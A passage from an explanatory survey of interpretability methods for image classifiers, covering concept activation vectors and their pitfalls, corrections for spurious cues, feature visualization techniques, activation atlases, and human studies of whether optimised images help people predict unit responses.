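The difference of means recovers the right direction only if the distractor *d* has the same average in both sets of images. Suppose that, in the same two-unit layer, *d* averages 3 in images with the concept and 1 in images without it. The difference of means is then (1, 0) + 2(1, 1), or (3, 2). Scaled to length 1, this is about (0.83, 0.55), so the sensitivity is about 0.55 and the TCAV score is 1. The pattern-based CAV now wrongly suggests that the concept counts towards the class, while the classifier CAV still wrongly suggests that it counts against the class.

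Nicolson and colleagues studied such correlations in Elements, a dataset of artificial images containing coloured and textured shapes. They trained one network on images in which every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and another on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. Both networks had a class called "striped triangles", which did not depend on colour. For this class, TCAV gave high scores to stripes and triangles in both networks, but also to red in the second.

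The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so the researchers thought it probably didn't use red. They attributed the high score to the similarity between the CAVs for red and triangle. Perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, but it doesn't rule out a small effect on the class score. Red reliably indicated a triangle during training, so the network may have learned to use it as extra evidence.

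A CAV can also encode the absence of other concepts. In these networks, the CAVs for colours that could not occur in the same shape often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the vector for red also represented "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting their scores.

A more thorough remedy is to analyse all the concepts together. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, ask how much of the variance in a layer each concept explains once the other concepts and the outcome are taken into account. Their method starts with a set of images labelled for every concept and for the outcome that the network predicts, such as melanoma. It then has two stages:

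1. A technique called partial least squares looks for a weighted mix of the labels and a weighted mix of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts this pair from the data and looks for another, until a new pair would add less than 1%.
2. For each pair, the method ranks the labels by their weight in the mix. The highest-ranked label gets credit for all the variance it can explain, and each later one gets credit only for what it adds.

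Suppose sex explains 30% of the variance in a layer, and income explains 12% on its own but only 1% more once sex is accounted for. ICON would attribute 30% to sex and 1% to income, whereas a method that examined them separately would report both as important. ICON would also report the remaining 69% as unexplained, suggesting that the list of concepts may be incomplete.

The researchers tested a VGG-16 trained on skin images without one artefact, the dark circular frame of a microscope lens, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. They evaluated the network on images to which they had added the frame, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always gave the frame less than 1% of the importance. Linear probes gave it a share that rose with the correlation, up to 12%. CAVs also rated it as important, including a version that uses covariance,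 as pattern-based CAVs do. When the researchers trained networks on images with the frame and made it more common among melanomas, the importance ICON gave it rose to as much as 43%.

In another case, a network seemed to predict binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON identified sex as the main concept in the network's output, while a linear probe also highlighted several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop is good evidence for ICON's explanation because it comes from changing the training data, not from another analysis of the same activations.

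If two concepts nearly always occur together, ICON can't determine from the data which one the network uses. By convention, it gives the shared credit to the stronger one. This produces few false alarms, which suits a search for likely shortcuts, but it could hide a weaker concept that the network also uses. ICON also assumes that the network represents concepts linearly, so a concept encoded in a more complicated way ends up in the unexplained share. In a hidden layer, ICON measures what the activations represent, not what affects the output. Early layers represented the microscope frame even in the network that didn't use it, so Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept to the final layers.

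### Disagreement between layers

A TCAV score describes a single layer, and another layer may give the opposite result. Nicolson and colleagues found that crosses appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer of a network trained on Elements, and against it in the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to count in favour of tigers and leopards in the second-to-last convolutional layer tested, but not in the earlier ones. Weak CAVs can't explain the disagreement, because the stripe classifiers were over 96% accurate in every layer.

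The researchers summarised such results with a consistency score:

consistency = |2(*p* − 0.5)|

Here *p* is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. The result is 1 if all the layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.868 over 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. The result was 0 for 2.1% of the concept-class pairs. For 14% of them it was 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

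Some disagreement between CAVs from different layers is expected mathematically. Two such CAVs are equivalent only if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations changes the later layer's activations by exactly the second, for every image. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is possible only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function whose output repeats each time the first CAV is added to its input. An ordinary network is very unlikely to meet this condition. A ReLU, for instance, passes on a change to a unit's input when the unit is active but blocks it when the input is well below zero. The researchers also searched directly for a vector in the later layer that would match the stripe CAV from the layer before, and the best one still left an error.

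*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) responds to the problem by combining the CAVs from all layers into one. The method first compresses each layer's CAVs to the same number of dimensions. It then trains a small network to give CAVs for the same concept similar representations across layers, and merges these into a global CAV. Finally, it converts the global CAV back into a vector for each layer and calculates TCAV scores in the usual way.

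This made the scores steadier across layers in all three networks tested, although for zebras the improvement was much smaller in ResNet50V2 than in the other two. The table gives the average score across layers for the class "zebra", with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Network | Concept | Ordinary TCAV | With GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Striped | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.699 (0.042) |
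| InceptionV1 | Zigzagged | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.503 (0.027) |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.593 (0.073) | 0.597 (0.050) |
| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.578 (0.051) | 0.597 (0.049) |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 (0.145) | 0.600 (0.017) |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618 (0.095) | 0.628 (0.031) |

GCAV's training explicitly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, so the smaller variation is not evidence that the scores are more accurate. If stripes affect the output through some layers' representations and not others, GCAV will tend to hide that. The method also doesn't reliably pick out the right concept. In InceptionV1 it separates stripes from zigzags more clearly relative to the variation, but in ResNet50V2 the two get the same average score, and in MobileNetV2 zigzags still score slightly higher than stripes for zebras. Maps of where each concept appears in an image are better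 evidence. In the GCAV paper's examples, these maps follow the zebra's body more closely than maps from ordinary CAVs.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and treating a disagreement as a finding. In their melanoma network, one layer indicated that a ruler in the picture made a malignant prediction more likely, and a later layer indicated the reverse. The two CAVs were almost equally accurate, so the researchers drew no conclusion about rulers.

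### Dependence on position

A CAV may represent a concept in only part of the image, because its weights can differ from one position to another. To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues calculated the length of the weight vector at each position. Positions where this length is close to zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity. CAVs for stripes on the left of an image had large weights on the left, as expected, while the average over many ordinary stripe CAVs was even across the image.

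In the melanoma images, the check exposed a less obvious bias. A CAV for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifier more accurate but only slightly evened out the weights, which suggests the network itself represented the borders unevenly.

The dependence of CAVs on position can be useful, because an analyst can use position-specific CAVs to test whether a network responds to a concept differently in different parts of the image. The researchers trained a network on a class that required a striped triangle on the left. CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while CAVs for stripes on the right often scored no better than random CAVs.

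### Correcting models that rely on spurious cues

If a CAV points to a misleading cue, such as a timestamp that happens to appear on melanoma images, researchers may be able to use the CAV to make the network ignore the cue. The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) family of methods does this in several ways. P-ClArC suppresses the part of the activations that lies along the CAV. RR-ClArC retrains the network with an added penalty on the square of the class score's sensitivity to the CAV.

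For this purpose, the CAV must point in the direction in which the cue moves the activations. In the two-unit layer from before, **a** = *s*(1, 0) + *d*(1, 1). If the class score is now the sum of the activations, it equals *s* + 2*d*, so the network uses the cue *s*. The gradient is (1, 1), and its dot product with the detector (1, −1) is zero, so RR-ClArC would apply no penalty. With the pattern-based direction, (1, 0), the sensitivity is 1, and training would reduce it.

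Pahde and colleagues compared pattern-based and classifier CAVs in RR-ClArC. They tested the corrected networks on ordinary images and on images that all had the cue added. For a ResNet-18 that had learned to rely on timestamps, correction raised accuracy on the images with the cue from 54% to 73% with a pattern-based CAV and to 60% with the best classifier CAV. But accuracy on ordinary images fell from 84% to 76% with the pattern-based CAV and by at most two points with the others. For a ResNet-18 that had learned to rely on brightness in the hand X-rays, the best classifier CAV did better, reaching 74% compared with 67% for the pattern-based CAV. For plasters on the skin, a real artefact in the dataset, correction made no difference to the ResNet-18's accuracy on images with the cue, perhaps because the network had hardly relied on plasters.

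Delzer and Bender (2026) independently compared correction methods under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They gave the methods very little data and made the misleading cue a strong predictor of the class. The images used to choose each method's settings had the same bias, as they often would in practice. They tested P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and two methods that do not use explanations. Of these two, Group DRO trains for the worst-performing group of images, and DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced sample. The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), adds training images with minimal changes that would reverse the network's decision.

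Methods that use explanations generally did better than the other two, which supports the idea of correcting a network through what it has learned. But the most consistent method, CFKD, doesn't use CAVs. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

The study also found two practical obstacles to CAV-based correction. First, someone has to label which images contain the cue, and an automatic tool for finding such groups had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Second, the images that best reveal a shortcut, such as melanomas without a timestamp, were so rare in the validation data that it was hard to tell which settings worked. A team could therefore choose a badly corrected network without noticing.

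### What CAVs are still good for

CAVs are best supported as a way to detect concepts. A classifier CAV is the right tool for determining whether an image contains stripes, for example, and its accuracy on new images measures how well it works. Those images should come from the setting where the analyst will use the CAV, because the CAVs from ADE20k and Pascal were so different. High accuracy does not show that the network uses the concept.

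TCAV is also useful for finding concepts that may influence a class. A result is more trustworthy if it holds in several layers, with different comparison images, with concept images from more than one source, and with vectors computed both by a classifier and by a difference of means. Even then, a correlated concept could be responsible, so an important conclusion needs an experiment that changes the images or the training data, like the one on binge drinking. A low or non-significant score is not enough to show that a network ignores a concept such as gender.

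A difference of means is usually the better starting point for correcting a network. It is most convincing when the analyst can add the cue to an image or remove it, and so check the CAV directly against the change in activations. The analyst also needs enough test images in which the cue appears without the class, or the class without the cue. These images show whether the correction worked, even if the CAV is imperfect.

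## Feature visualization: images optimised to excite a unit

Network Dissection and TCAV rely on a set of photographs, so their results depend on what those photographs contain. In its basic form, feature visualization needs no photographs. It starts from a random image and changes the pixels step by step until the image strongly excites a chosen part of the network, whose weights stay fixed.

### The first version

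Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called the technique activation maximisation. The simpler option was to search a dataset for the images that excite a unit most. But then a researcher has to decide how many images to keep, find what they have in common, and work out which part of each image matters. Erhan and colleagues searched all possible images of a fixed overall strength instead:

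*x*\* = arg max *h*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ

Here *h*(*x*) is the unit's activation for image *x*, and ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* as a vector of pixel values. Without a limit on length, a first-layer unit would have no best image, because doubling every pixel doubles the weighted sum. With the limit, the best image is a scaled copy of the unit's filter. If a unit has weights of 3 and 4 on two pixels and the length must be 1, the best image is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a weighted sum of 5.

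Deeper units have no such simple solution, so the researchers used gradient ascent. They set each pixel to a random value, calculated how fast the activation would rise as each pixel increased, and moved all the pixels a small step in that direction:

*x* ← *x* + η ∂*h*/∂*x*

The number η sets the step size. After each step they rescaled the image to the average length of the training images, and they stopped when the activation hardly rose. Training a network uses much the same calculation but adjusts the weights instead of the image.

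For a given unit, searches from nine random starts usually produced roughly the same pattern, which mostly excited that unit and not others. But the networks were small, had no convolutions, and were trained on 28×28 images of digits or 12×12 patches of photographs. On 20×20 patches, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) later applied the technique to convolutional image classifiers.

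### Noise and how to suppress it

In a large convolutional network, plain gradient ascent produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the unit. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) do not fully understand the cause, but suspect that pooling and strided convolutions, whose filters move more than one pixel at a time, are an important part of it.

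With 2×2 max pooling, the gradient is zero for all but the largest value in each block. Each step therefore raises one value in four, and the next step is likely to raise the same one. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every other pixel twice and the rest once, so the gradient tends to alternate between strong and weak. Both effects push the image towards a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues think the patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a network.

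One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

*x*\* = arg max [*L*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)]

*L* is the activation to maximise, *R* measures some unwanted property of the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for *R* is total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels.

Suppose a unit's activation is 4*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are neighbouring pixels that both start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. Without a penalty, the first two steps give (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4), and the gap between the pixels grows by 0.2 with each step. With λ = 1 and a penalty of (*x*₁ − *x*₂)², the second step gives (0.76, 0.44), and the gap never exceeds 0.5.

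The penalty also weakens real edges, because they too are large differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, is slightly better.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Moving a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so steps taken at different shifts largely cancel out, whereas an eye or a curve looks much the same after a small shift. Olah and colleagues report that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on fine detail.

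A learned prior uses a model of real images to keep the result realistic. One method optimises the list of numbers that a GAN's generator turns into a picture, instead of optimising the pixels directly. This gives the most photorealistic results, but it is hard to tell which details come from the network under study. For example, the generator may add a body to a dog's face even if the unit responds only to the face.

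### Optimising waves instead of pixels

Olah and colleagues also changed how they represented the image during optimisation, using a Fourier transform to rewrite it as a sum of waves. These range from broad waves that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The researchers rescaled the waves to equal energy, then applied gradient ascent to the rescaled values. They also removed the correlations between colours, which they measured in the training images.

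The two-pixel unit shows why this helps. Suppose that the brightness shared by two neighbouring pixels varies ten times as much in photographs as the difference between them. The pixels can then be written as *x*₁ = 10*u* + *v* and *x*₂ = 10*u* − *v*, and the activation becomes 60*u* + 2*v*. From zero, a step of size 0.001 along this gradient gives *u* = 0.06 and *v* = 0.002. The pixels rise almost equally, to 0.602 and 0.598, whereas an ordinary step raised one twice as much as the other.

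This change of coordinates, known as preconditioning, changes the route the search takes but not which images score best. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently pushes towards it. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. The images kept improving over very long runs, which suggests that the search had not yet converged. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce noise when they turned off all the other remedies.

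The standard recipe in Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) combined preconditioning with random transformations. Over 2,560 steps, it repeatedly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. On GoogLeNet, it produced images of edges for the early layers, then textures, patterns and parts of objects for later layers.

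### Choosing what to excite

The picture depends on which activation the search maximises.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | Likely effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| One position of a unit | Its activation at that position | One pattern, in the region that affects that position |
| A whole unit | Its activations added up over all positions | The pattern repeats across the picture |
| A whole layer | The sum of all its squared activations | Patterns that already excite the layer get stronger |
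| A class | Its logit or its probability | Objects and textures that favour the class |
| A direction | The dot product of the activations with the direction | A mixture of what several units respond to |

Olah and colleagues optimised most of their images to excite a whole unit. DeepDream, known for its hallucinatory pictures, optimises images to excite a whole layer.

*Feature Visualization* reports that maximising a class's logit, its score before the softmax, produces better images than maximising its probability. The usual explanation is that the search can raise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes. For example, if the only two classes are zebra and horse, and both have a logit of 2, raising the zebra logit to 4 or lowering the horse logit to 0 gives zebra a probability of 0.88, but only the first requires more evidence of a zebra. The paper suggests that the softmax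 may also just make optimisation harder.

An image can also be optimised to excite a direction, such as a CAV or the sum of two units. Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs this way and got images of corgis and knitted textures. When Olah and colleagues added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable images too, but less often than single units did, which agrees with the rotation test in Network Dissection. *SALVE* (2025) applied the method to features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

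### Several images for one unit

An optimised image may show only one of the things that excite a unit. To find others, Olah and colleagues optimised several images at once and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image *a*, they calculated a Gram matrix, *G*ₐ, whose entry for units *i* and *j* is

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ *A*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) · *A*ⱼ(*x*, *y*)

The sum runs over all positions, and *A*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) is the activation of unit *i* at position (*x*, *y*). The matrix records which units are active together but not where, so moving the same pattern to another part of the picture hardly counts as a difference. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the matrices, added up over all pairs of images:

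*C* = −Σₐ Σ_b≠a cos(*G*ₐ, *G*_b)

The search then maximises this term together with the unit's activation.

The diverse images for unit 143 of module 4a suggested that it mostly responded to fur, whereas the single optimised image had suggested the tops of dogs' heads. The single image had eyes and downward curves, but some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. Photographs supported the fur interpretation, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. For a unit in module 5a, the diverse images showed several kinds of ball.

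The diversity term can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, or make images differ in unnatural ways. For example, the ball images did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. Some units were polysemantic, such as unit 55 of module 4e, whose images showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that single units are not necessarily the right parts of a network to interpret.

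### The case for optimised images

The main argument for optimising images instead of using dataset examples is that optimisation, as Olah and colleagues write, "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." If most dogs in a dataset stand on grass, the photographs that most excite a fur unit will often contain grass, but an optimised image should contain grass only if grass raises the unit's activation.

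Optimising an image is meant to separate the features that excite a unit from those that merely occur alongside them in photographs. Plain gradient ascent suits this purpose because every change to the image follows from its effect on the activation, whereas choosing photographs involves no intervention. But plain gradient ascent produces mostly noise, and the remedies weaken this advantage to different degrees. Random shifts favour patterns that survive shifting, while a learned prior can bring back the correlations that optimisation was meant to remove. Olah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realism and the risk of misleading correlations.

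The argument also applies only to the activation that the search reaches. This may be far higher than any photograph produces, and weaker activations often have different causes. Photographs cover the range from weak to strong activations, and Olah and colleagues used them to check their interpretations of optimised images. Later experiments tested how well people can predict a unit's behaviour from optimised images.

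### Activation atlases

Pictures of single units don't show which combinations of units a network normally uses. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues mapped these combinations in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They ran a million training images through InceptionV1 and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. They used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and optimised an image for each average.

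The usual objective, the dot product with the average vector, can favour activations that are large but point in the wrong direction. Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied the dot product by the cosine similarity raised to a power *n*. If the target direction is (1, 0), the activation vector (10, 10) has a dot product of 10 and (8, 0) has a dot product of 8. With *n* = 1, their scores become 7.1 and 8, so the vector that points in the target direction now scores higher.

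For each cell, they also estimated which classes it supports by multiplying its activations by the gradient of each class's logit. In module 4d, the cells that supported "fireboat" showed windows, cranes and water. The window cells supported "streetcar" even more strongly.

The atlas also gave the researchers testable predictions. When they compared the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found a cell that seemed to represent both a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching of a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's prediction to "great white shark", while a larger one changed it to "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 images of the relevant class, and changed the prediction to the intended class about 40% of the time. With the best corner and size for each image, the success rate rose to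 about half.

These tests are useful evidence because they check what a person has learned from the pictures against the network's behaviour. However, the researchers selected promising cases, and some comparisons of classes did not yield a patch that worked. An atlas shows only activations that occur in its sample, and its layout depends on the settings of the mapping algorithm. Averaging can hide features if the cells are too large. Atlases from different layers or networks are also difficult to compare, because similar features can end up in different places.

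### Larger networks

The 2017 recipe worked less well on newer architectures. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the optimised images had much more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do, a problem they did not see in older networks such as VGG.

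Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phase, which determines where the wave's peaks and troughs fall:

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r*e^(*i*φ))

Here *r* holds the fixed strengths, φ the phases, and *F*⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. People rely more on phase than on strength to recognise objects, and fixing the strengths stops the search from adding more fine detail overall. The method needs no penalty, and its only random transformations are cropping and added noise. It also averages the gradients over the whole search to find the parts of the image that mattered most, and makes the rest transparent.

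Fel and colleagues made images for 500 classes from a newer ResNet and showed them to six other classifiers. The classifiers recognised 82–97% of the MACO images, compared with 20–64% of those from the 2017 method. But more realistic images can excite a unit less. In a test on another vision transformer, removing the cropping, noise and transparency made the images less like photographs of their class but raised the average logit from 5.1 to 11.7. Fel and colleagues also warn that an image may need to depart from the natural mix of waves to reveal a misleading cue that the network uses.

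*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to match the activations of real images instead of maximising the activation. It takes photographs of a class, or image patches that strongly excite a unit, and makes the new image's activations follow a similar distribution in several layers. To do this, it sorts both sets of values and sets each activation's target to the reference value of the same rank. If three positions of a unit have activations of 0.2, 5 and 1, and the sorted reference values are 0, 2 and 3, the targets are 0, 3 and 2. This reduces the unusually high 5, which discourages endless repetition of a pattern.

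To measure how recognisable the images were, Görgün and colleagues asked CLIP, the image and text model behind CLIP-Dissect, to name the class.

| Network | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

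CLIP recognised a larger share of VITAL's images for ViT-L-16 than of real photographs, so images probably score higher on this test when they are typical of their class. The test can't show whether the network relies on everything in them. Much of the original causal argument also no longer applies to VITAL, because grass in the reference photographs can now appear in the image. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem for units inside the network by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit, so the result depends on how accurate those estimates are.

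Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best image at all. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600. Likewise, the image that best balances activation against a penalty can be quite unlike the images that normally excite a feature. They propose drawing samples from the distribution

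*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) e^(β*s*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of a natural image, *s*(*x*) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. In practice, a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, stands in for *p*(*x*).

On 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, the images that Zhou, Luo and colleagues generated with a diffusion model scored higher than MACO's on an automatic measure of image quality (0.58 against 0.42), at a similar average activation. But a diffusion model is a learned prior, so it has the drawback that Olah and colleagues described in 2017. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

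## Whether optimised images help people predict a unit

If an optimised image shows what makes a unit respond, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009, but nobody measured how well people can do this for units inside a network until more than ten years later. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared optimised images with photographs that strongly excite the same unit, which are a much simpler aid.

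### Choosing between two photographs

Each trial concerned one unit of InceptionV1. Participants saw two photographs, one that excites the unit strongly and one that excites it very little, and had to pick the one that excites it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly excite the unit, and the other side showed nine with very low activations. The references were either images made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues or photographs from ImageNet. A control condition had no references.

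Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with no references. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images and were more often very confident.

Optimised images therefore help a good deal, but photographs help more. If people guess with a 50% chance of being right whenever they don't know the answer, 82% accuracy with optimised images means that they knew the answer in 64% of trials, and 92% accuracy with photographs means that they knew it in 84%.

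A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the original comparison online with 260 crowd workers.

| Experiment | References | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
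| Second, in the laboratory | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, in the laboratory | 1 strong | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65% | 84% |

People predicted more accurately with photographs each time, though the size of the gap varied. This was also true for nine units that the researchers had picked because their optimised images looked easy to interpret, mostly from examples published by Olah and colleagues. Accuracy on these units was slightly but not significantly higher than on randomly chosen ones. This is some evidence that published visualizations are not unusually informative, although nine units and ten people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

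The task favours photographs in one respect, because the reference photographs and the photographs to be judged come from the same dataset. Two pictures of golfers may look alike in many ways unrelated to the unit, so a participant could match them without knowing which part of the picture matters. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is to predict a unit's responses, but it doesn't settle whether optimised images are better for separating causes from correlations, which was the main argument for making them.

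### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues designed a second task to test that argument directly. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square of 90×90 pixels, about 16% of the image. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excites the unit more.

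If the unit responds to dogs' heads and the photograph shows a dog on grass, the right choice is the copy with the square over the grass. If optimised images isolate causes, they should help more than photographs do in this task.

The researchers tested 18 units and recruited crowd workers until each of five groups had 50 people who passed the quality checks. One group saw nine optimised images and another saw nine photographs. A third saw five photographs and four optimised images, and a fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the region that activates the unit most. The fifth saw no reference images.

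Accuracy was 68% with optimised images (67% in the paper's results section) and 60% with no references. The other three groups scored 66–67%, and the four groups with references did not differ significantly.

People scored 60% without any information about the unit, which they could do by guessing that it responds to something prominent. The researchers found that always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63%, as does always choosing the copy in which the square covers the more uniform region. Optimised images therefore improved on these rules, which ignore the unit, by only about five percentage points.

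This is good evidence against a large causal advantage for optimised images, but the test is coarse. A square big enough to hide a dog's eye will usually hide much of its face, so participants had little chance to use finer knowledge, such as whether the unit needs the eye or the whole face. Some trials were also hard because the two copies excited the unit almost equally, and accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation.

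Images made with MACO may help people more than those made with the 2017 method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar occlusion experiment with 174 participants, who saw images made with the 2017 method, images from one of two versions of MACO, or no visualization. Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group with the 2017 method. No group saw photographs, so it is unclear whether MACO's images would help more than photographs do.

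Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL with 58 people, asking for ratings and descriptions rather than predictions. In one task, participants described an optimised image of a class in their own words, and a language model scored how close the description was to the class name. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 above those of the other methods. In another task, participants rated how well an image matched photograph patches that strongly excite a unit. VITAL had an advantage there because it uses such patches to make its images. Both results show that people find VITAL's images easier to recognise, but someone can recognise a picture of a dog without being able to predict which dog photographs will excite the unit.

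### Newer networks and harder questions

Borowski and colleagues ran all their experiments on InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Later networks are larger and more accurate, and there were reasons to hope their units would be easier to interpret. A network with more units can more easily avoid storing several features in each one, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

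In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine networks using the two-photograph task. These ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all their quality checks.

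People were about 80% accurate for every network when the references were photographs. None of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), scored slightly lower. Among these networks, those that classified images better or made more human-like decisions did not tend to have more interpretable units.

Photographs again helped people more than optimised images did. The comparison may be a little unfair to the newer networks, since researchers had developed the standard recipe for optimised images mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they could not revisit every choice. Optimised images were considerably more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, as expected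 if such training suppresses the patterns that make optimised images noisy. Photographs were still far more useful for this network.

The same researchers also made the task harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP. The photographs to be judged had originally come from the two extremes of a unit's activations. The researchers replaced them with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at this level still activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does, but accuracy with optimised images dropped almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. Accuracy with photographs fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test optimised images.

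Units that were easy to predict in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder ones. The researchers considered whether moderate activations might form a separate group with different causes, which would make the comparison unfair. They found that activations formed a single smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top. This doesn't prove that the same features cause activations at every level, and Oikarinen and Weng's later results on weaker activations suggest that they often don't. Either way, both kinds of reference image help people predict a unit's ordinary responses much less than the 82% and 92% figures suggest.

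### Solving the task by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Participants see images that barely excite the unit as well as images that excite it strongly, so they can sometimes answer by elimination. If the images that barely excite the unit show corn and so does one of the two photographs, the other photograph is probably correct, and participants can choose it without knowing what the unit responds to.

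To measure this, they replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which contain little or no information about what activates it. Accuracy was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, when it should have fallen to 50%.

The difference affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, participants scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the ViT is about 27 above its own. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible. The ResNet's baseline leaves room for 40 points of improvement, of which participants gained 58%, and the ViT's leaves room for 46, of which they gained 57%, so the networks are about equal by this measure. The data clearly do not support the original ranking, and they support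 the reverse only weakly.

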